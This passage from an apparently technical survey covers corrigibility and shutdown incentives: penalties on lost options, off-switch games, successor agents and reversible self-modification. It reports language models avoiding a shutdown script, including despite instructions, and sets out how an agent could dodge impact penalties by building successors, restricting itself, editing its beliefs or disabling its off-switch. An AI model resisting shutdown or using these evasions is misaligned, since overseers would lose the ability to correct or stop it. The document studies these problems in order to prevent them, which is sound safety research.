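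A fixed penalty for goal changes can therefore work, but Holtman warns that a very large one would cause problems in a more complex world. The agent would devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites. People could also extort cars from it with even barely credible threats to change its reward function. Both problems get worse as the penalty grows, which is a reason to base the penalty on the actual loss.

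Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, removes the incentive to resist correction by changing the reward itself. The agent can refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so it has no reason to use more expensive methods of prevention. Its reward for an action is then

Q(s, the action while refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

where Q is the action's value under the original goal and δ is a small bonus. The first term is the same whether or not the agent accepts, so the agent chooses the actions that serve the original goal and accepts updates for the sake of the bonus. It receives this reward before the action takes effect and gives no weight to later rewards. Changing its own goal therefore comes too late to increase the reward.

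Hudson tested this in a grid world where an agent picks fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. The intended behaviour was to keep picking as if no update were coming and to accept the update if it came. The agent with the transformed goal came closest to this. An agent with a large bonus for receiving updates came nearly as close, but it often passed over ripe fruit next to it to look for supervised fruit.

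Even with this method, a penalty is still useful because an agent may accidentally cut off the channel for updates while doing something else, or do great damage before anyone asks for an update. Hudson suggests clarifying the incentives for conservative actions and cites work on AUP as an example.

### When an option is worth less than nothing

Keeping an option open can do harm if the later chooser has different standards. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this in a 1955 paper about people whose preferences change predictably over time. Suppose a person gives every later reward half the weight of an immediate one, and can take either 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today these are worth 3 and 5, so the person prefers to wait for the 10. Tomorrow they will be worth 6 and 5, and the person will take the 6. Removing the option of taking 6 is therefore worth 2 to the person today. Ulysses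 had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens for the same reason.

Tětek and colleagues note that exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same γ for each further step, is the only form of discounting that avoids such reversals without depending on the date. The formulas used for option value discount this way, so a change of goal can cause a reversal but the passage of time alone cannot. Suppose the agent waits for the test of the new module, but an update in the meantime makes it care only about speed, and a bad module is faster. The agent will then install the module only if the test shows that the module is bad. By the agent's original standard, waiting is now worth ½ × (−2) = −1, while installing the module at once is worth 1.

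Here, news makes the outcome worse. The proof that QOV is never negative does not apply, because it assumes that an agent who receives news will use it to choose better by the original standard. The agent should commit itself now, before its goal changes. A penalty for closing off options would discourage that commitment.

David Kreps, another economist, gave the case for flexibility in 1979. Kreps considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later, without knowing what they will want by then. If the person's preferences over menus satisfy certain axioms, the value of a menu A has the form

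Σ over possible later tastes k of [max over x in A of Uₖ(x)].

Adding an item can never reduce this sum. The sum has the same structure as E[V_R], the agent's expected ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right.

Strotz and Kreps reach opposite conclusions because they treat later preferences differently. Kreps's formula treats every possible later taste as a legitimate guide to what the person should have. In Strotz's examples, the present self regards the later preference as a mistake. An artificial agent can face both situations. If the principal sends a new goal through an authorised channel, that goal belongs in Kreps's sum, and options that would serve it are worth protecting. If a software fault produces the new goal, options useful only for that goal should count as liabilities. An agent that gives up the ability to rewrite its own goal may therefore be making a useful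 commitment, provided the principal can still rewrite the goal.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a position between these in a 2019 book about decisions that change what a person values. He argues that the person should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. For an agent that can write its own goals, the weights are critical. Suppose the chess player expects to earn 6 out of a possible 10 by playing on. If it adopts the goal that always returns the maximum, it will earn nothing by its present goal and 10 by the new one. If the new goal has weight w and the present one has weight 1 − w, the change is worth 10w, so the agent should make it if w exceeds 0.6. With w = 1, it is a hedonistic agent. Giving weight to future selves may be fair to people, who have little power to choose what they will value, but an agent with that power can always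 create a successor that is easy to satisfy. A designer therefore has good reason to give no weight to goals the agent wrote for itself.

### Agents that make themselves certain

An agent can also destroy QOV by editing its beliefs, even if its goal stays the same. If it sets its probability that the new module is good to 100%, it calculates a QOV of zero and installs the module immediately. At the true odds, this loses 0.5 in expected value.

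If the designer uses the agent's own beliefs to calculate the penalty for deleting the old copy, the agent can lower that penalty from 1 to 0 by editing the belief before it deletes the copy. To prevent this, the designer has to penalize the edit itself, using the probabilities the agent held before making it. Under those probabilities, the penalty for the edit is 0.5, the difference between waiting for the test and installing at once.

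RR and AUP do not use the agent's probabilities about which goal is right, but they are open to similar errors because they rely on a model of what each action does. If the agent edits its model so that broken vases repair themselves in it, the agent will calculate that breaking a vase has no lasting effect on what it can reach.

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues do not cover edits to the agent's beliefs, because they hold those beliefs fixed. A natural extension is for a realistic agent to judge an edit by its present beliefs as well as its present goal. The agent would then see no benefit in false certainty, although it might still drop unlikely possibilities to save computing time. This rule has the same drawback as judging by the present goal. If the agent's present beliefs are wrong, it will see an edit that corrects them as damage.

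An agent may also lose the ability to learn without becoming certain of anything. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues, who found that changes that improve an agent's performance can erode the statistical conditions for later learning. For example, an agent may become able to fit so wide a range of patterns that a limited number of corrections no longer teaches it a general rule. The principal can still correct the agent, but the corrections have little effect on what it does in new situations. In the formula for W, this means the agent no longer responds properly when somebody announces R, so the charge would include this loss if tests detected it.

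### Successor agents

An agent may be able to avoid a penalty without changing its own goal or beliefs, by building another agent. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The formulas for relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measure what the original agent could do, not what the agent it builds could do.

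In Armstrong's example, a robot gets its task reward by reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty that depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot nearby and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever serves the task. During construction, the first robot's quickest route to the red button stays the same, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so the second robot can work without restriction.

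The inaction baseline is harder to avoid, because the second robot has to keep the first robot's measured abilities close to what they would have been under inaction. But the second robot can still acquire great power of its own, as long as it does not use it to change those measurements. Armstrong concludes that this undermines the purpose of AUP much more than that of RR. AUP is meant to stop an agent from gaining power, which the successor can still do freely, while RR is meant to stop an agent from losing options, and the original agent is still penalized for losing them after it builds a successor.

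The original agent can also use this trick on itself. If it can block itself from turning while it walks, it can pass close to the red button without becoming more able to reach it. Armstrong argues more generally that if a penalty depends on which actions an agent can take, the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting those actions.

One response is to measure effects on the world, whoever causes them. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, from the same series of posts, considers a penalty that compares the expected values of a very large number of facts about the world. Building a successor still helps the agent avoid this penalty with the stepwise baseline, but not with the inaction baseline. In the comments, one reader suggested auxiliary rewards that any robot can trigger, combined with predictions of what happens while the original agent does nothing. The predictions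 would then include the successor's actions, so building it would incur a penalty. The reply was that this penalty might still be smaller than the penalty for any other useful course of action.

As a different remedy, Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward and penalising only increases in the agent's ability to earn that reward. An agent gains power to do better at its task, but a successor that kept its measured ability at the task low would also prevent it from doing better, defeating the purpose of gaining power. Armstrong answered that the agent could still avoid the penalty by programming the successor to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finished on schedule, but not if it finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn would then have the same value at every step, so building would incur no penalty. Once the successor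 was running, the agent could do nothing and still incur no penalty. Turner largely accepted this and took the problem's persistence through several redesigns as modest evidence that it is hard.

The charge based on W does not have to identify successors, because W is low if somebody announces R and the machines running at the time ignore it, whether those machines are the original agent, a modified version or something that agent built. Making the prediction is again the difficult part. Hudson's method for successors avoids predicting how successors will behave by penalising a known list of actions that create agents unwilling to accept correction, but Hudson leaves open how to define such actions in general.

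### Paying to have fewer choices

Armstrong's self-restriction trick also makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to constrain its choices later. In the post's example, a robot is eight steps from a blue button that is worth r. An auxiliary function gives p for reaching a red button seven steps away, to the south. The direct route to the blue button takes the robot within three steps of the red one, while a 46-step detour keeps it further away. The robot can also block itself from moving south for a fixed time, incurring only the AUP penalty, and then take the direct route.

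With γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, the post's formulas give these totals:

| Course of action | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block, then direct route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot does best by blocking itself from going south, even though it would not have gone south anyway. The block's only benefit is that it changes how the penalty measures the robot's abilities. This result depends on the parameter values. With γ = 0.95, the robot loses more than it gains by blocking itself, so it takes the direct route without the block.

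The starting-state and inaction baselines can create the same incentive as the stepwise baseline. The incentive comes from the assumption that the agent will take the best possible actions for each auxiliary goal, so blocking some of those actions changes the result. An agent that can edit its own code can add such a block through ordinary self-modification, and AUP can reward it for doing so even if the block serves no other purpose. The penalty based on W instead discourages such blocks. If somebody might later ask the robot to go to the red button, moving closer to it counts as a gain, and a block that would stop the robot from complying counts as a loss.

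## Shutdown and self-deletion

An agent that has been switched off can do nothing, so any measure of the agent's own options will count shutdown as an almost total loss. Models of sequential decisions often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that agents tend to avoid such states because these states close off later choices, and that only a very particular reward function would make an agent prefer shutdown. A penalty for lost options can therefore give an agent more reason to stay on and to stop people from switching it off.

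### Whose options count

The principal's losses differ from the agent's. People can often restart a stopped agent if its code and memory survive, but they may have no way to stop one that has disabled its off-switch.

Suppose an agent is due to work for 100 days. With a probability of 95%, its goal is right and it earns its principal 1 a day. Otherwise its goal is wrong and it costs the principal 5 a day, until the principal notices after 10 days and switches it off. With a working switch, the agent is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 to the principal. The next table shows what the principal can expect to lose from four events on the first day:

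| Event | Expected loss to the principal |
|---|---|
| Somebody stops the agent by mistake and restarts it a day later | 0.7 |
| The agent deletes itself, and reinstalling a copy takes a day | 0.7 |
| The agent disables its off-switch | 22.5 |
| The agent deletes itself and no copy exists | 92.5 |

An agent that counts only its own options and models shutdown as final would count a mistaken shutdown as a total loss and disabling the switch as no loss. The principal's figures also depend on how much the principal trusts the agent. If the chance that the agent has the wrong goal is above one in six, disabling the switch is worse for the principal than deletion without a copy.

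W predicts what the code in place will actually do when somebody announces the right goal, so the option-value charge based on W reflects the principal's losses. Disabling the switch lowers W because the agent can then ignore the announcement. Stopping the agent lowers W only by the value of the work it would have done before somebody restarted it.

These figures assume that stopping the agent does no harm in itself, which would be false for a car on a motorway. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives three conditions that together guarantee that an agent will not harm its overseer: the agent obeys shutdown instructions, it is cautious (immediate shutdown is not expected to do harm), and the overseer is vigilant (they give the instruction whenever carrying on would be worse). Carey also warns that an agent may continue to affect the world after shutdown through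 copies of itself.

### The off-switch experiments

Turner and colleagues built a grid world called Correction to test whether attainable utility preservation (AUP) makes an agent easier to switch off. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent touches an off-switch, which disables it. The agent cannot reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

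Krakovna and colleagues used the same world to test relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility with different baselines. The table shows what the agents did to the switch:

| Penalty | Baseline | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, absolute changes | Stepwise inaction | Left it alone | No result |
| AUP, decreases only | Stepwise inaction | Disabled it | No result |
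| AUP, absolute changes | Inaction | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| AUP, decreases only | Inaction | No result | Disabled it |
| RR, absolute changes | Inaction | No result | Left it alone |
| RR, decreases only | Inaction | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| AUP, absolute changes | Starting state | Disabled it | Left it alone |

With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with one in which it is already off. If it disables the off switch, it can do much more than it could in that situation. An absolute penalty penalises this gain, but a penalty that counts only decreases does not. This is the main argument for penalising gains in ability.

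The papers disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that the penalty for disabling it was too small to stop their agent. Their agent planned with a perfect model, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error, which may explain the difference.

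Krakovna and colleagues also note that the contrast between absolute and decrease-only penalties disappears in another off-switch environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. The results therefore depend on how the designer represents being off. They show which penalties give an agent a reason to disable a switch in one very small world, but are weak evidence about how those penalties would work elsewhere.

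### A penalty of 1 or 250

AUP passed this test only when the agent predicted the delayed effects of its actions. To show why, Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step in which the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect these points forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. If it does nothing for one step, they put the value at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference:

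1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1.

But if the agent kept doing nothing, it would soon be off and could collect no more points. Compared with that outcome, disabling the switch is worth 250. AUP leaves out most of this difference because it is calculated as if the agent will make the best later choices for each auxiliary goal. For this goal, the best choice is to disable the switch a step later. Inaction rollouts correct this by predicting what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing.

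At the default weight λ of 0.67, an agent without rollouts receives a penalty of 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003, for disabling the switch. It can then go to the goal, where it receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.67 for ending the episode. The net gain is about 0.33, so it disables the switch. Turner and colleagues report that agents without rollouts left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which makes the penalty for reaching the goal larger than the reward.

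With rollouts and the same scale, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.67. The agent would lose about 0.34 overall by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. If the goal were worth 2 instead of 1, the agent would gain about 0.66 and disable the switch. AUP penalizes disabling the switch, but the reward for a sufficiently valuable task will exceed the penalty.

### Accepting shutdown without seeking it

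An agent that never resists shutdown may still be useless if it switches itself off whenever it can. Turner and colleagues therefore want an agent to have a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to shut itself down.

AUP's charge for unprompted self-deletion follows from its formula. A deleted agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary function, so Qᵢ(s, delete) = 0 for each one, leaving aside any reward in the step when it deletes itself. The penalty is then

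Σ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) = SCALE(s).

Dividing by the scale gives 1, so the agent's penalty is the full weight, λ. RR gives a similar result. Without discounting, its penalty is λ times the share of all states that the agent could have reached by staying on but can no longer reach.

The AUP penalty for self-deletion is the same whether or not anyone has kept a copy of the agent, as long as the agent's model treats deletion as final. But for the principal in the earlier example, a copy reduces the loss from 92.5 to 0.7. The penalty may also be too small to prevent self-deletion. If an agent loses 1 point at every step and cannot reach any goal, deleting itself for a penalty of 0.67 is better than continuing.

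AUP with rollouts separates accepting shutdown from seeking it, provided that the shutdown will happen without the agent's help. Once the principal has pressed the switch, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so accepting it incurs no penalty and resisting it incurs a penalty of about λ. But if the agent has to carry out the shutdown itself, doing nothing means staying on, so obeying would incur a penalty of λ.

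Language models acting through software can face this situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, which newer ones have since overtaken, avoided shutdown and continued to answer problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

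In a follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to use the command, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about how AI systems would respond in a catastrophe, because it used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. The first result may only show that the models were trying to finish their assigned work. But the follow-up suggests that a clear instruction can matter more than any estimate of the value of continuing to run.

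### The human as option holder

A designer can give an agent a reason to let people decide whether to shut it down, instead of penalising it for resisting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth U to a human. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows U, and the robot has a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

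A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Asking is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the robot's best choice without asking is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to ask is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This has the same form as quasi-option value (QOV), the gain from being able to use later information if one postpones an irreversible action. Each equals the average value of the best informed choices minus the value of the best uninformed one. In the off-switch game, however, the human makes the informed choice and so holds the option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same connection by comparing their result with the theorem that free information never has negative value.

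If U is +3 or −2 with equal odds, asking is worth 1.5 and acting at once is worth 0.5, so Δ = 1. This equals the QOV in the planning module example, which has the same payoffs. The value of information there was only 0.5 because the agent gave up a period's benefit by waiting. The off-switch game has no such delay, so its value of information is 1.

A confident robot still has a reason to ask, but a much weaker one. If the chance of +3 is 99%, Δ is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the robot will act without asking if waiting would lower the payoff by more than this. The robot must also believe that the human's decision depends on U. If the human allows the action half the time regardless of its value, asking at even odds has an expected value of 0.25, and the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting.

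### Fallible humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch, because the toddler would not know when to use it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of asking for any set of beliefs about U and any pattern of human error. Let p₊ be the chance that the human decides correctly when the action is good, and p₋ the chance when it is bad. Asking is then worth

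P(U ≥ 0) · p₊ · E[U | U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · (1 − p₋) · E[U | U < 0].

The first term is the gain from good actions the human allows, and the second is the loss from bad ones the human allows by mistake. If U is +3 or −2 with equal odds and the human judges either case correctly with probability p, asking is worth 2.5p − 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5, so asking is better only if p is above 60%.

An independent test of the planning module also becomes useless at 60% reliability. Below that level, the agent can ignore the test, so the test's value stays at zero. But a robot cannot ignore a human who has already switched it off, so its incentive to ask becomes negative (Δ = −0.25 at p = 50%). The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be. If the chance of +3 is 99%, the robot will ask only a human who is right more than 99.3% of the time.

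People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With the original payoffs and even odds, Δ is 0.81 at β = 1, 0.07 at β = 5 and −0.09 at β = 10.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain about what the human wants, but this also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others that reaches the related conclusion that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. This argument depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, and the off-switch exists partly because that model may be wrong.

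### A wrong prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove an agent's incentive to defer to a human. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ, and the agent treats the human's recommendations as evidence about it. In 10% of cases, an error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

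The faulty agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. It is uncertain about θ, as the designer intended, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. Its QOV is therefore zero, and it ignores both the human's advice and an instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the human recommends.

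Hard-coding the response to a shutdown instruction solves this version of the problem. The human first recommends the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A sound agent earns 1 and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the human can give the order, the faulty agent takes it and the expected value is negative again.

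Carey also considers giving the agent a large reward for shutting down. The faulty agent then obeys, but the sound one shuts itself down too, so the human gains nothing from either. A more precise reward would equal what the agent expects to lose by shutting down. Its behaviour then depends on small side effects. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the order would leave it worse off, but even a trivial gain from avoiding the order is enough to make it do so.

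### An agent that expects to learn

Even a correctly programmed agent may stop deferring to humans once it has learned enough. If a robot knows that its action is worth +3, asking a human who is right 95% of the time is worth only 2.85, so acting without asking is better. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that an agent may resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later.

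Suppose an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be the right one. A compromise between them would score 4, whichever is right. People know the right goal and would score 6 by pursuing it without the agent, while the agent could score 10 if it knew the goal. If the agent can choose only between compromising and shutting down, it shuts down. If it can also stay on and identify the goal by watching people, it expects to score 10 and has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

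The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. With the original payoffs, asking a human who is right 90% of the time is worth 1.25. If the robot disables the switch, learns U by itself and then decides, it can expect 1.5 minus the utility it loses by learning U. It will therefore disable the switch if that loss is less than 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U.

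One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them. Arbital accepts that a prior that reliably led to the right goal would solve most of the problem. The objection therefore matters most when the agent's prior rules out the right goal or makes it learn the wrong one, as the sign error does in Carey's example. Such an agent will become confident in a mistaken goal, and its own calculations will give it no reason to keep the switch, even though it is the agent that people most need to be able to switch off.

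### Ranking deference above everything else

Other designs do not require an estimate of what shutdown is worth. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Impact is measured with a version of AUP, so the penalty for lost options ranks below deference. The deference objective scores +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off unprompted.

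The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting scores 2α₁ more than acting without approval on the first objective. On truthfulness, impact and the task together, acting could score at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ more than waiting, where B is the largest size the task's utility can have. Nayebi therefore requires

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Deference still has a numerical weight, but no possible task reward can outweigh it. Under AUP, a task reward greater than λ can outweigh the penalty for self-deletion.

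This design does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about its goal, so a wrong prior cannot remove the incentive to defer. The result also holds in the setting of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the human and the agent may each see things that the other does not. In that game, giving the human more information can make an ordinary reward-maximising agent less willing to wait, whereas Nayebi's agent waits in every case. The drawbacks are that it waits even when the human's judgment is poor, so the car would let the toddler decide, and that somebody has to approve every action.

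Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each of three safety margins has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where γ is the discount factor. One of these margins is always less than α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄ because the first four weights are in descending order. The conditions can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent with such a low discount factor gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step or two. At γ = 0.1, the upper limit on the chance of failure also grows about tenfold with each additional step. The single-step result is much more useful if the agent has accurate measures of all five objectives.

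Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct also puts human control first and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026).

### Making shutdown cost nothing

Holtman's safety layer uses compensation instead of ranking. Its correction term makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button that changes its rewards, so the designer does not have to estimate the amount of compensation in advance.

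But an indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the button for its principal. In another simulation of the car factory, the agent could press the button itself or disable it permanently, with a small effect on production in that step. If either action reduced production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if it rose by 1%, the agent pressed or disabled the button. Carey found the same fragility. Holtman recommends building the agent and the button so that tampering always uses up substantial resources. That should work if the designer can foresee all the ways of tampering, but the agent still gives no weight to the principal's loss from a disabled button.

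The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between shorter and longer lifetimes. Thorstad sets out the theorem behind this proposal. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers being off will press the button itself. Thornley's agents have preferences only between lifetimes of equal length, so they have no reason to do either.

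Thorstad questions how much the theorem shows about the danger of resistance, because it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences should respond to it, much as a dog may want to eat something but drop it when told to. The off-switch game relies on the same mechanism, which can fail when the agent's reward function is wrong, as with Carey's faulty agent, which receives the request but carries on.

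Cullen and colleagues trained agents of Thornley's kind in grid worlds in 2026, according to Thorstad. The agents collected coins and could change how long the game lasted. The training rewarded them for choosing each available length equally often, which the researchers measured by

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of a game of length l. With two possible lengths, this has its maximum of 1 when each has a probability of ½. The training also rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They came close to the maximum on both measures.

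Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100 coins, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each game half the time and averages 50.5. The two are equally useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that this measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

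*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine these approaches. It adds a shutdown instruction to a version of the off-switch game. The robot can leave the instruction to the human, block it, or trigger it itself. Incomplete preferences have gaps like those in the preferences of Thornley's agents. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some objectives so far above others that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one.

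A ranking could address a problem that neutrality does not solve. A perfectly neutral agent that could either delete itself now or continue to the end of its task would delete itself half the time, even though nobody had asked it to. Nayebi's agent would lose points on its highest-ranked objective by doing so, and an AUP agent would incur a penalty of λ.

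## Keeping self-modifications reversible in practice

A designer who cannot predict how a new version of an agent will behave can still lower the charge for installing it by making the change easier to reverse. In the planning-module example, an agent that installs the new module and keeps a copy of the old one faces a charge of 1 − q, where q is the probability that somebody restores the copy after a bad result. Raising q takes work, because somebody has to store the copy, test that it can be restored and monitor the new module.

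### The most a copy is worth

If the agent can learn the new module's quality only by running it, keeping a copy of the old module raises the value of installing the new one from 1 to 1 + q. When restoration is certain, the agent should therefore give up at most 1 for the copy. If the new module would otherwise run for ten more periods instead of one, the copy would avoid ten times the expected loss and be worth up to 10.

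The value of a copy also depends on what the agent would do without one. If an independent test is coming, waiting is worth 1.5, so the copy adds at most 0.5. If no test is coming and restoration is certain, the copy is worth the most, 1.2, when the module has a 40% chance of being good. At 90% the copy is worth only 0.2, because the agent will probably never need it. At 30% it is worth 0.4, because an agent without a copy would leave the module alone and lose nothing.

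In practice, q depends on somebody noticing that the module is bad and deciding to go back, and on the restoration working. If people notice and act on 90% of bad modules, and restoration then works 80% of the time, q is 0.72.

### Recording what a change will overwrite

EvoUndo, the system that Sah and colleagues built, deals with whether restoration works. It covers changes to an agent's harness, the software around a language model that holds its settings, prompts and tools. It handles each change as follows:

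1. Before the change m, a capture program w records the values that m will overwrite and whether each one existed. If m raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, w saves the 30. If there was no timeout before, going back means deleting the setting.
2. The system applies m and keeps a receipt, R, for anything the change creates, such as a network connection whose identifier did not exist beforehand.
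3. A recovery program u tries to rebuild the starting state s from the new state, the record and the receipt: ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), R(s)).
4. The system compares ŝ with s. It also checks for itself which parts m altered, and rejects the change if its declared list of effects leaves any out.
5. It repeats the test from other starting states. A recovery program that always sets the timeout to 30 would pass in the original state and fail wherever the timeout had been 45.

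The main experiment used 10 starting states for developing the recovery program and 40 hidden ones for judging it. Half of the hidden states had an unfamiliar structure. To pass, a program had to succeed in at least 19 of the 20 states in each half.

A language model wrote one change, with a recovery program, for each of 600 tasks:

| Part of the harness | Improved capability and passed recovery | Did not improve capability enough | Improved capability but failed recovery |
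|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Tools | 38 | 15 | 47 |
| Middleware | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| Event listeners | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| Files and connections | 26 | 39 | 35 |
| Several parts at once | 29 | 40 | 31 |
| Total | 281 | 122 | 197 |

Of the 478 changes that improved capability, 41% came without a working way to undo them, yet all 478 would have passed a test of capability alone. Middleware is a chain of filters that handle requests in a fixed order, so a recovery program has to restore each filter's position as well as its content.

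To find out why the 197 had failed, Sah and colleagues used a conventional program with full access to the starting states to try to construct a recovery for each one. It succeeded with 48 using a basic recovery language, which had commands for settings, prompts, tools and routing. It succeeded with 191 using a richer language, which added commands for middleware, listeners, files and connections, and for undoing several operations in reverse order. The program failed on the other six, but they may still be recoverable. Most of the failures therefore came from missing commands, not from irreversible changes.

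Given four attempts and general feedback on its errors, the language model repaired 180 of the 197 cases in the richer language, close to the 191 that language allows, and none in the basic language. The 180 repairs brought the number of tasks with a useful and recoverable change to 461 out of 600. When the model was shown exactly where the restored state differed from the original, it repaired 38 of the 48 cases that could be repaired in the basic language.

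On 300 new tasks, testing from 20 development starting states instead of 2 cut the false positive rate from 16.8% to zero. It also cut the share of successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%, partly because the stricter test rejected programs that would have met the final standard.

A simpler method did better than EvoUndo's recovery programs in another test, where a second, legitimate change followed the first and the aim was to undo only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness failed on all 300 tasks because it erased the second change too. A selective copy, which saves only the values that the first change touched and writes them back, worked on all 300 when the second change affected a different part of the harness, and on 159 when it affected the same part. The recovery programs worked on 243 and 131 respectively, and never succeeded where the selective copy failed. A designer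 should therefore copy whatever software can write back directly. Sah and colleagues intend recovery programs for cases where that is impossible, but have not shown that the programs do better there.

All these results concern modelled software state and do not cover model weights or services that other people run. They cover goals only as stored text. EvoUndo could restore the wording of a goal in a prompt, but its tests compare stored values and do not check what the agent then pursues.

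### Putting recovery out of the agent's reach

A faulty self-modification can also break the code that would undo it. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, call this fate-sharing and address it by dividing the agent's software into two layers. The agent can edit the upper layer, which contains its prompts, tools, memory rules and even its procedure for improving itself, but not the lower one. The lower layer keeps a permanent history, stores earlier versions and contains a "guardian" that controls whether a new version takes effect. The code, the agent's stored data and its working environment each have their own rollback mechanism.

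With this arrangement, a new planning module could not delete the copy of the old one or disable the means of restoring it. But somebody still has to notice that the new module is bad. Exo's default guardian checks only that the new version builds, so a module that runs without errors but plans badly would pass.

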